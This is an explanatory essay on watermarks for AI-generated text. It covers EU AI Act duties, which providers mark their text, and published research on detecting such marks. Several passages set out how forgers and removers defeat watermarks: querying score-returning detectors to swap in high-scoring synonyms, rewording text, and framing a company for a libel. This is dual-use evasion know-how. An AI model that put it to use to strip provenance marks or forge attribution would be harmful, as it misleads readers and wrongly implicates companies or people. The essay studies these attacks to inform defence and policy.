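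Claude's version of SynthID-Text is probably hard to learn too, depending on its undisclosed settings. Since neither company's watermark identifies the user, a forger can frame only the company. If the watermark contained customer numbers, as some researchers have proposed, the forger could also frame a particular customer for the libel.

### Recognising a forgery

Learned forgeries imitate a watermark unevenly, because the forger has seen common word sequences many times and rare ones hardly at all. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) develops statistical tests for the traces this leaves. When Jovanović and colleagues applied them to 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text, the tests reliably separated forgeries from genuine text, given enough text. A company could use them to expose a campaign of forged articles, but a single libel of 200 tokens might be too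 short. The tests also look for signs of learning, so they don't address a genuine profile with one word changed.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) aims for a mathematical guarantee instead. It defines how close two texts are. A text should pass the check if it contains a long enough passage close to something the model wrote, and nobody should be able to make any other text pass. This would rule out a libel written from scratch. But a robust scheme has to count a text as close to the original when only one word has been replaced, so the altered profile would still pass.

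### What an open detector gives away

If only the company can run the detector, the surgeon has to ask the defendant whether its model wrote the libel. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) describe this conflict of interest and a privacy problem. Someone who wonders whether a model wrote a summary of their medical record may not want to send it to an AI company to find out.

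If the company published the key, anyone could forge the watermark, because the same key is used to add and detect it. The company could instead keep the key on its own servers and let the public submit texts to a detector, but attackers could then use the results as feedback. How much this helps them depends on what the detector returns.

In October 2026, Milis and colleagues measured how often watermark forgery and removal succeed. For forgery, they tried to make the detector flag human-written answers, averaging 220 tokens, by having a model reword them or by replacing a tenth of the words. The table shows the success rate of the better forgery method next to that of removal by rewording.

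| What the detector returns | Forgery, Aaronson's scheme | Forgery, green list | Removal, Aaronson's scheme | Removal, green list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no access) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 70% | 90% |
| Yes or no | 0.6% | 1.1% | 81% | 96% |
| A score for each token | 56% | 79% | 99.9% | 100% |

If a detector shows a score for each token, a forger can write a libel and swap in the synonyms that score highest. A single p-value for the whole text is nearly as useful, because the forger can change one word at a time and see how the value changes. A detector that reports p-values, as Mistral's does, is therefore much riskier to open to the public than one that returns only yes or no. With a yes-or-no detector, the success rate of forgery stays close to chance, while that of watermark removal rises by up to 11 percentage points, using an attack that already mostly worked without the detector.

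Those forgers knew nothing about the watermark beforehand. A yes-or-no detector would be more useful to someone who had already learned part of it. If each version of the libel has a 15 percent chance of passing, as in the larger SynthID-Text test, the forger needs a detector to find out which versions pass. Testing 20 versions would give the forger about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.85²⁰) of finding at least one that passes, assuming the attempts are independent.

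The company can make this harder by limiting the number of queries, checking users' identities and watching for many versions of the same text. If the detector returns scores, adding noise to them also helps. Pang and colleagues forged a green-list watermark with 98 percent success using about three queries per token, or roughly 600 for the 200-token libel. They then added noise computed from the submitted text and a secret key, so that submitting the same text again returned the same noise and the forger could not average it away. The success rate of this forgery method fell to zero, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2 to 97.2 percent. The noise was less effective at preventing removal of the watermark.

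Milis and colleagues propose switching at random between two keys, as in Meta's first TextSeal scheme, but releasing a detector for only one key and keeping the other secret. Genuine text should score about equally well on both. If a forger uses the public detector to raise the libel's score, only the score for the public key rises, and the company can detect the imbalance.

This catches careless forgers better than careful ones. A forger who saw token scores from the public half, and stopped once the text seemed likely to pass the company's full test, got past both that test and the check for imbalance in up to 45 percent of attempts. Milis and colleagues accurately call the remaining risk real but bounded, but 45 percent is too high for a court to treat a flag as proof. The danger would largely disappear if the company ran the detector on its own server and returned only yes or no, but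 then other platforms could no longer run it themselves, which is one of the main reasons for releasing it. The altered profile gets past the check for imbalance in either case, because a change made without regard to the keys weakens both halves equally.

### Watermarks that anyone can check

C2PA metadata already uses digital signatures. Only the company can sign, but anyone can check the signature with a public key, which can't be used for signing. Fairoze and colleagues hide such a signature in the text itself.

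In their scheme, the model first writes a short passage normally. The software computes a hash of the passage, signs it and adds some redundancy to tolerate a few errors. It then has the model write the rest of the text in blocks, redrawing each block until its one-bit hash matches the next bit of the signature. To check a text, anyone can compute the hashes, reassemble the signature and test it against the opening passage.

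A forger without the private key cannot write a new libel that passes the check. To pass, they have to copy a stretch of text that the company signed, and the designer can set the minimum length of that stretch. The surgeon, the newspaper and the court can run the check without asking the company or showing it the text.

The disadvantages are length and fragility. A common type of signature has 512 bits. If each bit took, say, ten tokens, the signature would need 5,120 tokens, or about 3,800 English words, even before the redundancy, so it would not fit into a 200-token article. The scheme also guarantees detection only if a long enough stretch of text survives unchanged, so light editing throughout a document can destroy the signature.

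Fairoze and colleagues hoped that a company could use such a watermark to refute accusations, since it would not have to answer for text without its signature. This would clear the company of a libel falsely attributed to its model, but it would also excuse the company for a libel the model did write, if the text was short or somebody had edited it.

*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a watermark meant to keep more of an ordinary watermark's strength. Its public detector is designed to make it hard for users to work out how to write the watermark themselves. But according to the paper, anyone with access to a detector could easily remove the watermark by trial and error.

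Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* that no existing image watermarking scheme was robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable at once. They proved that such a scheme could exist if software could reliably recognise when two pictures look alike. The best programs at the time failed because an attacker could make them treat different pictures as the same. Such a scheme is harder to build for text, which has much less room to hide a signature.

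### Who can use the detectors

As of December 2026, the public cannot paste a text into Anthropic's or OpenAI's detector. Anthropic's is in a "private preview". Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can request access through a form, as can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Its free Claude Content Checker is open to everyone, but it reads only the signed metadata in files.

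People have to apply to use OpenAI's text detector, and OpenAI is starting with researchers, but its tools for recognising its own images and audio are already public.

Google has released SynthID-Text as open-source software, The Decoder reported. Developers can use it to mark and check text from their own models with their own keys, but they cannot use it to test for Gemini's watermark, because Google keeps that key secret. In May 2025 Google announced a separate portal, SynthID Detector, which covers text, images, audio and video, and opened a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers.

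A newspaper could therefore have the libel tested, but the surgeon would need to find an organisation with access to each detector. Scott Aaronson, whose proposal began this line of work, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" to see the EU law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, 2 December 2026). The next section covers the Code of Practice's own rules on access.

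### Would public access cause wrong accusations?

The companies argue that access should be restricted because people would use the detectors to make wrong accusations. OpenAI adds that views about the responsible use of text detection are still developing.

False positives are the easier part of this problem to fix. A public detector could reject short texts and use a much stricter threshold than a researcher would. If the scores for OpenAI's psychology passages follow a bell curve, a detector that accepted only texts of at least 800 tokens could have a false positive rate of one in a million and still find about 94 percent of the watermarked ones. It would miss far more in mathematics or heavily edited text, but missing a watermark would not lead to a false accusation.

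A more serious problem is that people misunderstand correct flags. Earp (2026) argues in *Watermarks are not the solution* that even perfect detection would not fix this. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) objects that the burden of marking falls mostly on people who use the tools properly. If everyone had a detector, more of these people would have to explain themselves to suspicious readers. A public detector would also make forgery more rewarding, because a false watermark harms the company only if somebody tests for it.

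But the present restrictions are poorly designed to prevent wrong accusations. Schools and universities are among the organisations most likely to punish someone over a flag, and Anthropic's list includes educational organisations but not their pupils. A teacher can test an essay, but the pupil cannot test earlier drafts to find which one first triggered the detector, or submit work written by hand to see whether it is flagged too. Suspicious readers without access can still use style-based detectors, which are open to anyone and also make errors.

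The risk of misuse is a reasonable argument against an unlimited public detector, especially one that returns scores. It is a weak argument for refusing someone who already faces an accusation and would use the detector to answer it. In the libel case, an independent laboratory could hold the company's key and test the article for both sides without revealing the key to the surgeon or the public. The surgeon would still have to trust that the company had handed over the right key, unless the company published a hash of each key when it started using it. The laboratory could then check the key against the hash.

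## What the law requires of providers

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate, and to make sure that people can detect the marks. Their technical methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Ordinary editing can destroy a text watermark, so how much the article requires of one depends mostly on how authorities apply that phrase.

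The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads each term. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference.

### The wording of Article 50(2)

The duty covers providers anywhere in the world if people in the EU use their systems' output. It applies to AI systems, such as chatbots, but not to models on their own. A company that only releases a model's files therefore does not have to build in marking, although the Commission encourages it to. Someone who turns those files into a chatbot under their own name becomes a provider and has to mark its output, even if they give it away under an open-source licence.

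"Machine-readable" means that software can find and extract the mark without human help, so a visible notice above an answer is not enough. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention watermarks, metadata and logs among the possible methods. A provider can rely on a mark that the model's developer already applies, but is still responsible for making sure it meets the law. The mark should show how the content was produced, not who made it, and the Commission tells providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose.

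Providers have a separate duty to make their text "detectable". A provider that watermarks its text but offers no detector breaks the law, because the people who may come across the text need a way to check it. Article 50(5) requires that they receive the information by the time of their "first interaction or exposure". Read literally, that would mean informing every reader at the outset. The Commission instead treats first exposure as the moment when someone wants to verify a text and opens the detector, so a reader who never becomes suspicious will not learn from the watermark that the text is AI-generated.

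The Commission also defines the four qualities. A method is effective if it lets people tell the system's output from other content, and reliable if the detector is accurate on unaltered content of every kind the system produces. It is robust if the detector stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks. It is interoperable if detection works across different providers' systems, whatever techniques they use.

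Providers have to achieve all this only as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Feasibility is an objective standard, so a small company cannot excuse a poor watermark by citing its lack of expertise. But no provider has to use an experimental method. The Commission defines the state of the art as what experts accept as good practice, which probably excludes watermarks based on meaning and those that anyone can verify. As good practice improves, providers have to update their methods.

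### What providers may leave unmarked

Article 50(2) exempts systems to the extent that they assist with "standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input. The Commission's examples of exempt changes include grammar and spelling corrections and minor style edits. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Article 50(2) also exempts systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

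More surprisingly, the Commission also lists translation among the exempt changes, because a translation preserves the meaning of the original. But a model's translation carries as much of the watermark as text the model invented, even though the law treats the two differently.

Some users of Claude complained that Anthropic marks more text than the Act requires. Edwards replies that the Act exempts providers from marking edited text but does not forbid them to mark it. Marking everything is also more practical, because the same chatbot both edits and writes text, and the software has to apply the watermark while the model is writing. To use the exemption, a provider would have to decide at the start of each answer whether the user had asked for editing or for new text, and a wrong guess could leave generated text unlawfully unmarked.

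The Commission places several other outputs outside the duty altogether:

- source code, including the comments that programmers write in it
- single words, captions and similar short strings
- messages between machines that no person sees
- a model's intermediate reasoning
- strictly technical documents that stay among a limited group of professionals inside the provider's and the user's organisations

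Leaving out code costs little in practice, since a watermark in it would be faint anyway.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU had published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, so older chatbots could lawfully produce unmarked text for another four months. Providers do not have to mark text generated before 2 August.

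A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including the best-known chatbots. National authorities generally supervise the rest, such as a bank's chatbot that runs on another company's model. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the rules can complain to an authority.

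### The Code's rules for text

Providers must obey Article 50(2) whether or not they sign the voluntary Code of Practice. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) describes the Code as a way to show compliance without having to devise one's own, and the Commission has since approved it for that purpose. But *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Authorities can still find that a signatory's watermark falls short.

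Signatories must use both signed metadata and a watermark for text in a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only one layer of marking, which must be a watermark if the text is longer than 200 tokens. The drafters acknowledge that a watermark may be less reliable at that length than in very long texts, but they require it anyway.

The Code does not require a mark on free-form text shorter than 200 tokens. The drafters chose this limit because they judged that current methods work with "at least a basic level of reliability" from that length, and they expect the limit to fall as methods improve. Until then, someone could publish a thousand generated posts of 100 tokens each, about 75,000 English words in all, and the Code would not require a mark on any of them. Providers will probably watermark many short answers anyway, because the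 software has to start watermarking an answer before its length is known.

Logging is optional, and a provider that relies on it alone does not comply. A provider that keeps logs must limit them to the system's output, let users control what it stores, and delete the records once they have served their purpose. These privacy rules make logging less useful, because a provider cannot use logs to identify a text after deleting its record.

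Signatories may not market tools for removing marks. They must also forbid users from tampering with metadata marks, either in their terms or in their documentation, although developers of open-source systems need only advise against it. The Code does not require signatories to forbid users from removing a watermark by rewording a text, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

### Access to detectors and the February deadline

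Under the Code, if the public may see a system's output, the provider must generally let the public use the detector for free. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes an exception for providers with fewer than a million monthly users, which may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run.

Free-form text has a broader exception. Because detection results for this text may be misleading, a provider can restrict its watermark detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on this exception to restrict access. It lasts until better detection methods become the state of the art. The pupil accused of cheating and the surgeon in the libel example are not experts of this kind, so neither can claim access.

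This exception creates an awkward incentive because a provider with a less reliable watermark has a stronger case for keeping the public away from its detector. Outsiders then have less chance to discover how unreliable the watermark is. The drafters' caution is reasonable because people easily misread detection results, but restricting public access makes independent testing by the admitted researchers more important.

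Those who do get access have the right to download a signed copy of a result, with a timestamp and a hash of the text, which would help if somebody later disputed the result. The provider has to delete the submitted text immediately after the check. If it goes out of business, it has to hand its detector to the authorities so that they can still check old texts.

By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors interoperable. They can agree on a standard way for software to send a text to the right detectors, or run a shared detector. They can also use a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that identifies which provider's detector to use. The Code also allows any other solution that works comparably well.

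For text, the choice affects how many people are falsely accused, because each extra detector that checks a human-written essay adds a chance of a false flag. A signpost would avoid this by sending the text to only one detector. But a short text has little room for a second mark, and because anyone can read a signpost, it would be easier to find and remove than the watermark. A shared detector would avoid these problems, but its operators would need to set stricter thresholds to keep the number of tests from increasing false flags.

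### What "reliable" and "robust" require

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires a "high level of reliability". Providers must show "low error rates" on their own system's output and on other content, and report how accuracy varies with a text's length and meaning. The measure does not set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false positive rate.

Without such limits, a provider can make the same watermark look good by emphasising either a high detection rate or a tiny number of false flags, depending on where it sets the threshold. To compare two providers, an authority would need both figures at the same threshold.

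Measure 3.3 lists typical changes that a watermark has to withstand, including replacing words, inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, and translating a text into another language and back. Marking and detection should "maintain intended performance levels" after these changes, though again only as far as is feasible, and the measure does not specify what share of marks must survive.

Without the feasibility clause, no text watermark in use could meet this requirement. OpenAI has signed the Code, but its detector missed most texts after testers replaced a quarter of the words. An authority could therefore ask OpenAI why it did not make its watermark stronger. OpenAI could reply that a stronger watermark makes the model's answers less varied. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how much variety a provider should give up for robustness, although a loss of variety could arguably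 count as a cost of implementation.

The same measure covers forgery by requiring providers to assess whether their methods can reveal that somebody has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where content came from. A word-choice watermark cannot reveal the one-word change to the surgeon's profile, so here too compliance depends on what is feasible for text.

Until the AI Office endorses common tests, providers use their own. They may invite outside experts to take part but do not have to. They must give their compliance documentation to the authorities on a reasoned request, but the Code does not require them to publish their error rates.

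### Who has signed

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, and the European Commission counted 266 by 18 November. Of those, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many signatories, such as Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona, are not known for developing AI, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the world's generated text the Code covers.

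Several large developers have not signed the Code, including xAI, Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They must still comply with Article 50(2) for any system it covers, but they have to demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's point by point, and warns that they may face more requests for information. Signing can also reduce a fine, because authorities may count a provider's efforts under the Code in its favour.

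### The separate duty to label published text

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally. When they publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest, they have to tell readers if AI generated or altered it. The Code suggests an icon with the letters "AI" near the headline. Private individuals, such as pupils using a chatbot for homework, are exempt, and so are platforms that only host other people's text.

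Matters of public interest include politics, health, the environment and much of economic and cultural life. The Commission's example is a newspaper that posts an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision. The Commission excludes fantasy novels, most advertising and a news summary that a chatbot gives to one user.

A publisher may leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must address the substance of the text and include fact-checking, so a spelling check or a quick approval is not enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

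Under these rules, a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by Claude without telling its readers, as long as an editor has checked it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. Yet someone who only asks Claude to proofread an email may send text that contains traces of a watermark. The table compares these cases with others, assuming that each text is longer than 200 tokens.

| Text | Must the provider mark it? | Must the publisher label it? |
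|---|---|---|
| Email after a grammar check | No, but it may | No, because it is private |
| Email written by a model | Yes | No, because it is private |
| Model-written article on a town council, checked by a responsible editor | Yes | No |
| The same article, posted without review | Yes | Yes |
| Model-written fantasy novel | Yes | No |
| Model's translation of a news article, posted without review | No | Apparently yes |

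The two cases are less contradictory than they look because the two duties serve different purposes. A provider must mark text according to how it was produced, and human review does not remove that duty, so the article contains much more of the watermark than the email. A publisher can avoid the label by taking responsibility for what the text says. Newspaper readers may care about both how an article was produced and who is responsible for it, but without access to the detector they learn only who is responsible.

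The last row is the reverse case. The Commission treats translation as exempt from marking, but also cites a reviewed translation as an example of text that needs no label because it was reviewed. This implies that an unreviewed translation needs a label, even though the provider did not have to mark it.

The exception for review is also hard to police. Publishers that sign the Code need a policy for human review, but they do not have to record that anyone reviewed a particular article. Even if an authority used a detector to show that a model probably wrote an unlabelled article, it might still be unable to prove that no editor had checked it.

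### China and California

China relies more on notices that people can see. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require chatbots and similar services to attach a visible notice to generated text and to record its origin in the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. A reader who receives the text unaltered does not need a detector to know that it is AI-generated, but anyone who pastes it into an email can leave out the notice and will lose the metadata.

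California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU duty, and commentators disagree about whether it covers text. Edwards writes that from 2027 it will require large platforms to watermark generated text and offer a free detector. But the statute as passed in 2024, Senate Bill 942, applies the duties to mark content and provide a detector only to images, video and audio, so a chatbot's written answers fall outside both.

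### Is compliance only symbolic?

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argues that laws of this kind encourage symbolic compliance. A company can announce a watermark and gain a reputation for responsibility while outsiders have no way to check how well it works. Doing more is risky for the company because an open detector helps attackers, secure access costs money, and it may lose users to rivals if it marks its text before they do. None of the laws and policies examined in the paper set a numerical threshold, so a company with a weak watermark could still claim to comply.

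They also tested five texts from an open Google model, using a research toolkit's version of SynthID-Text. The detector found the watermark in four of the originals but in none of the ten paraphrases and summaries that another model made. This is weak evidence about commercial watermarks because the marks were barely detectable even in the originals, the best of which scored 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52. The legal argument does not depend on this test.

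One proposed remedy is a shared set of tests with a public register of results. Independent auditors would submit texts to each company's detector without seeing its keys, and regulators would enforce the standards.

Since Nemecek and colleagues wrote in May 2025, a year before the final Code, the EU has dealt with part of their complaint. Providers now face fines and must offer a detector, with free access for regulators and independent researchers. But the EU has not adopted their proposals for common tests, compulsory outside audits and published results, which would let the public judge a watermark.

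Edwards is more sympathetic to the law's approach. She concluded that Anthropic was not in breach after the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool meant to remove Claude's watermark, because Article 50(2) requires only what is feasible at the state of the art, and every text watermark is vulnerable to some extent. The Act does not prohibit Meyer's tool either, since the duty to mark falls on providers. Using the tool might still breach Anthropic's terms of service.

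A standard tied to the state of the art has an advantage over a fixed number because it becomes stricter as methods improve. If lawmakers had written a detection rate of 80 percent for 200-token texts into the Act, a provider could stop improving its watermark once it reached that figure. Under the present wording, a watermark that complies today may not comply in two years.

The weakness is that the state of the art depends on what the industry accepts as good practice. If all the large providers use weak watermarks and test them privately, weak watermarks become the accepted practice and the standard stays low. Published comparisons help prevent this. When Meta and Mistral report better detection rates than OpenAI, an authority has evidence of what may be possible and can ask OpenAI to explain the difference, though it would still have to run the same test on each system before comparing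 them.

Symbolic compliance is therefore a real danger under the present rules, but not inevitable. The AI Office could greatly reduce the danger by endorsing common tests and requiring every provider to report its detection rate at the same false positive rate. Edwards doubts that even a well-enforced duty would reach the people who cause the most trouble, because unscrupulous users evade the automatic marks that ordinary users accept. She compares the duty to the failed attempts to make senders label their spam.

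## Which text is marked today, and which is not

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral have announced text watermarks for their own products, but none marks everything its models write. As of December 2026, whether a generated text carries a watermark depends first on the model, and often also on the user's country, the product and the developer's settings.

### Provider by provider

Google was the first company to watermark the text its models generate. According to the blogger mvidmar, it was still the only company with a text watermark in regular use in mid-2026. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reports that Google marks most of its models' text with a system called SynthID.

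Anthropic's coverage is the easiest to look up, because the company lists the 19 Claude models, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, that watermark their text worldwide. The watermark applies in the Claude apps, in the programming tool Claude Code and in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. It also applies to supported models used through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The main gap is six older models whose watermark is reliable only at default settings, so a developer who changes them can unintentionally produce unmarked text.

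OpenAI adopted text watermarks later and more narrowly. On 31 July, it promised in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) to extend its marks to text "as standards and tooling continue to mature". Rijo reports that when the company announced its textGrain watermark in October, it said eligible users of ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in the EU would get it by default over the following weeks. API customers in any country could switch it on for certain models, but it would otherwise stay off. ChatGPT users outside the EU would still get unmarked text.

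It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished the rollout. The company did not say which users are eligible, and the Japanese site Timewell (2026) could not confirm on 6 November that the watermark had reached individual users. OpenAI's grace period ended on 2 December (Loupia, *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*, 2026), so the watermark should be in place by now, but few outsiders can check.

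Even a complete rollout would miss much of the ChatGPT text that Europeans read. If someone in Toronto has ChatGPT write an article for a website read in Paris, the article carries no watermark. An authority might object, since the EU duty also covers output that people in the EU use. OpenAI says starting in one region gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

Mistral released its marking tools on the day the grace period ended. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, the watermark is always on in its chatbot, Vibe, but off by default for developers who use its API or Studio platform, because some may prefer to add their own marks. Customers who run Mistral's models on their own machines have to set up and store their own keys, so Mistral's detector presumably cannot recognise their text. Mistral has opened a public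 page for checking content, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers for text.

There is less evidence about Microsoft and Meta. Both have signed the Code, which commits them to watermarking longer free-form text, and Meta's researchers developed TextSeal and its successor, but none of this shows that the text in either company's products carries a watermark today.

xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed. Timewell describes xAI's chatbot Grok as slower than its rivals to mark text. Chinese law does not require DeepSeek or Alibaba to use watermarks.

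| Provider | Text with a watermark | Main gaps or doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 listed Claude models, worldwide | Six older models if a developer changes certain settings |
| Google | Most generated text, including Gemini's | Extent of the unmarked remainder |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users; API customers who switch it on | Users outside the EU; API text by default; progress of the rollout |
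| Mistral | Vibe; API and Studio customers who switch it on | API and Studio text by default |
| Microsoft | Claude models sold through its cloud service | Text from its own products |
| Meta | Unconfirmed | Has signed the Code and published its own schemes |
| xAI | Unconfirmed | Has not signed the Code |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Unconfirmed | Have not signed the Code; Chinese law relies on notices and metadata |

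### Models that anyone can run

Mistral's chatbot also offers models made by other companies, and Mistral watermarks the text those models generate too. It can do this because most text watermarks are applied when each token is sampled, and whoever runs a model controls the sampling, even if another developer trained it.

This makes open-weight models the hardest case. When someone asks Claude a question, the draw takes place on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so the user can only try to remove the watermark afterwards. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer chooses the software that makes the draw. They can get unmarked text, without paraphrasing or losing quality, by using software that draws the token in the ordinary way.

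Companies that host open-weight models for others can easily add a watermark, now that free software such as vLLM supports it. But the EU duty does not apply to companies that only release a model's files, and an authority would struggle to find an individual who runs a model at home. No one can recall the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

### Building the watermark into the model

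Researchers have tried to solve this by training the model itself to write watermarked text, so that even ordinary sampling produces the pattern. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu, Li and colleagues trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model whose text was watermarked during sampling in the usual way.

For example, an unmarked model might give "overcast" a probability of 0.6 after "The weather today was cold and". If a green-list watermark raises this to 0.92 in the teacher, training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the student also gives "overcast" about 0.92. The student never receives the key, so it has to learn from examples which words the key favours after which other words.

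Gu and colleagues found that models could learn several watermarks well enough for a detector to identify them reliably, though watermarks that distort the text less took far more examples to learn. The models lost the watermark when the researchers trained them further on ordinary text. This is a serious weakness because people routinely train open-weight models further for particular jobs. A law firm that trained one to answer legal questions, for example, could erase the watermark without knowing it existed.

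*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark in which the developer adds a small random number to the model's score for each token in the vocabulary and keeps a secret list of these numbers. The model then writes tokens with positive numbers slightly more often than it otherwise would. To test a text, the detector adds up the listed numbers for its tokens. The total should be near zero for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

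Christ and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about what the remover knows, nobody can remove this watermark without ruining the model. They also added random noise to the weights of two small models. By the time the noise had cut the detection rate to 50 percent, the text's quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100. But random noise is a crude attack. Further training on human text pushes the model towards that text's word frequencies, which can weaken the pattern while improving the writing.

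In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested existing methods against the changes that users commonly make to open-weight models. These include further training, quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and merging, which combines the weights of several models. They concluded that none of the existing methods was durable enough. That result is almost two years old, and better methods may appear, but even a durable watermark would mark only text from models released with it, and users who disliked it could keep using older models.

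### Why few companies wanted to go first

OpenAI had a working text watermark years before it released one. In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that internal documents described the tool as "99.9% effective", according to Search Engine Journal. That figure is hard to compare with the results OpenAI later published for textGrain because it comes without a text length or false positive rate. OpenAI said the tool withstood simple paraphrasing but not rewording by another model. It also feared harming people who used ChatGPT for harmless purposes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*.

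OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. In its survey, nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not. How many users a company loses by watermarking therefore depends on whether its competitors do the same.

A simple game with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose two companies each decide whether to mark their text. Each company that marks produces a benefit of 1 for both, for example because both can filter generated text out of their training data more easily. A company that marks alone also loses business worth 3 to the other. In each cell, company A's result comes first:

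| | B marks | B does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| A marks | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| A does not mark | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A does better by not marking. A gets 4 instead of 2 if B marks, and 0 instead of −2 if B does not. B faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma neither marks and both get 0, although they would each get 2 if both marked.

A legal penalty can change the outcome. If a company expects to pay a fine of f for not marking, its results without marking fall from 4 to 4 − f and from 0 to −f, so marking is the better choice in both cases once f is greater than 2. This expected fine is the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a large maximum fine has little effect if authorities hardly ever check.

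Evidence from image generators suggests that few companies mark their output voluntarily. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU duty took effect. Only 38 percent had adequate machine-readable marks, and 18 percent had adequate visible labels for deepfakes. The study did not cover text, but companies had even less reason to mark text, since text watermarks are weaker than image watermarks and easier to lose.

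Google does not fit the game well, because it marked Gemini's text for about two years while its main rivals did not. One explanation is that Google gained something from the watermark, such as a way to recognise its own models' output. Another is that hardly anyone noticed. Techdirt remarks that many people were upset about Anthropic's watermark even though Google already seemed to be doing something similar. If so, publicity about a watermark causes more displeasure than the watermark itself. This would also account for the strong reaction to Anthropic, which published a detailed explanation.

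The survey has a weakness too, because people who say they would use a product less may not do so, particularly if the text reads as well as before. Some users did cancel their Claude subscriptions in August 2026, but cancellations announced online do not show how many customers a company lost overall.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 nevertheless look much like the game. It marks ChatGPT's text by default in the EU, where its rivals have the same legal duty, but not elsewhere, where a user who dislikes watermarks could easily switch to an unmarked rival. Anthropic accepted the risk of losing such users by marking its text worldwide. The two companies' choices could test users' reactions better than a survey, if either published figures on how many people left.

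Even in Europe, the law does not end the incentive problem, because users can also switch to an open-weight model on their own computer. As these models improve, users give up less by switching, and the companies that mark their text risk losing more users.

### What readers make of unmarked text

As more providers mark their output, readers may start to assume that a person wrote any text without a mark. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues studied a similar mistake. They tested whether warnings on some false headlines make people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings.

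In one of their experiments, 1,568 people in the United States saw true and false headlines and said which they would consider sharing on social media. With no labels, they would have shared 29.8 percent of the false headlines. When the researchers stamped some of the false headlines as false, the figure fell to 16.1 percent for those but rose to 36.2 percent for the false headlines without a stamp. Participants apparently took the missing stamp as a sign that somebody had checked the headline.

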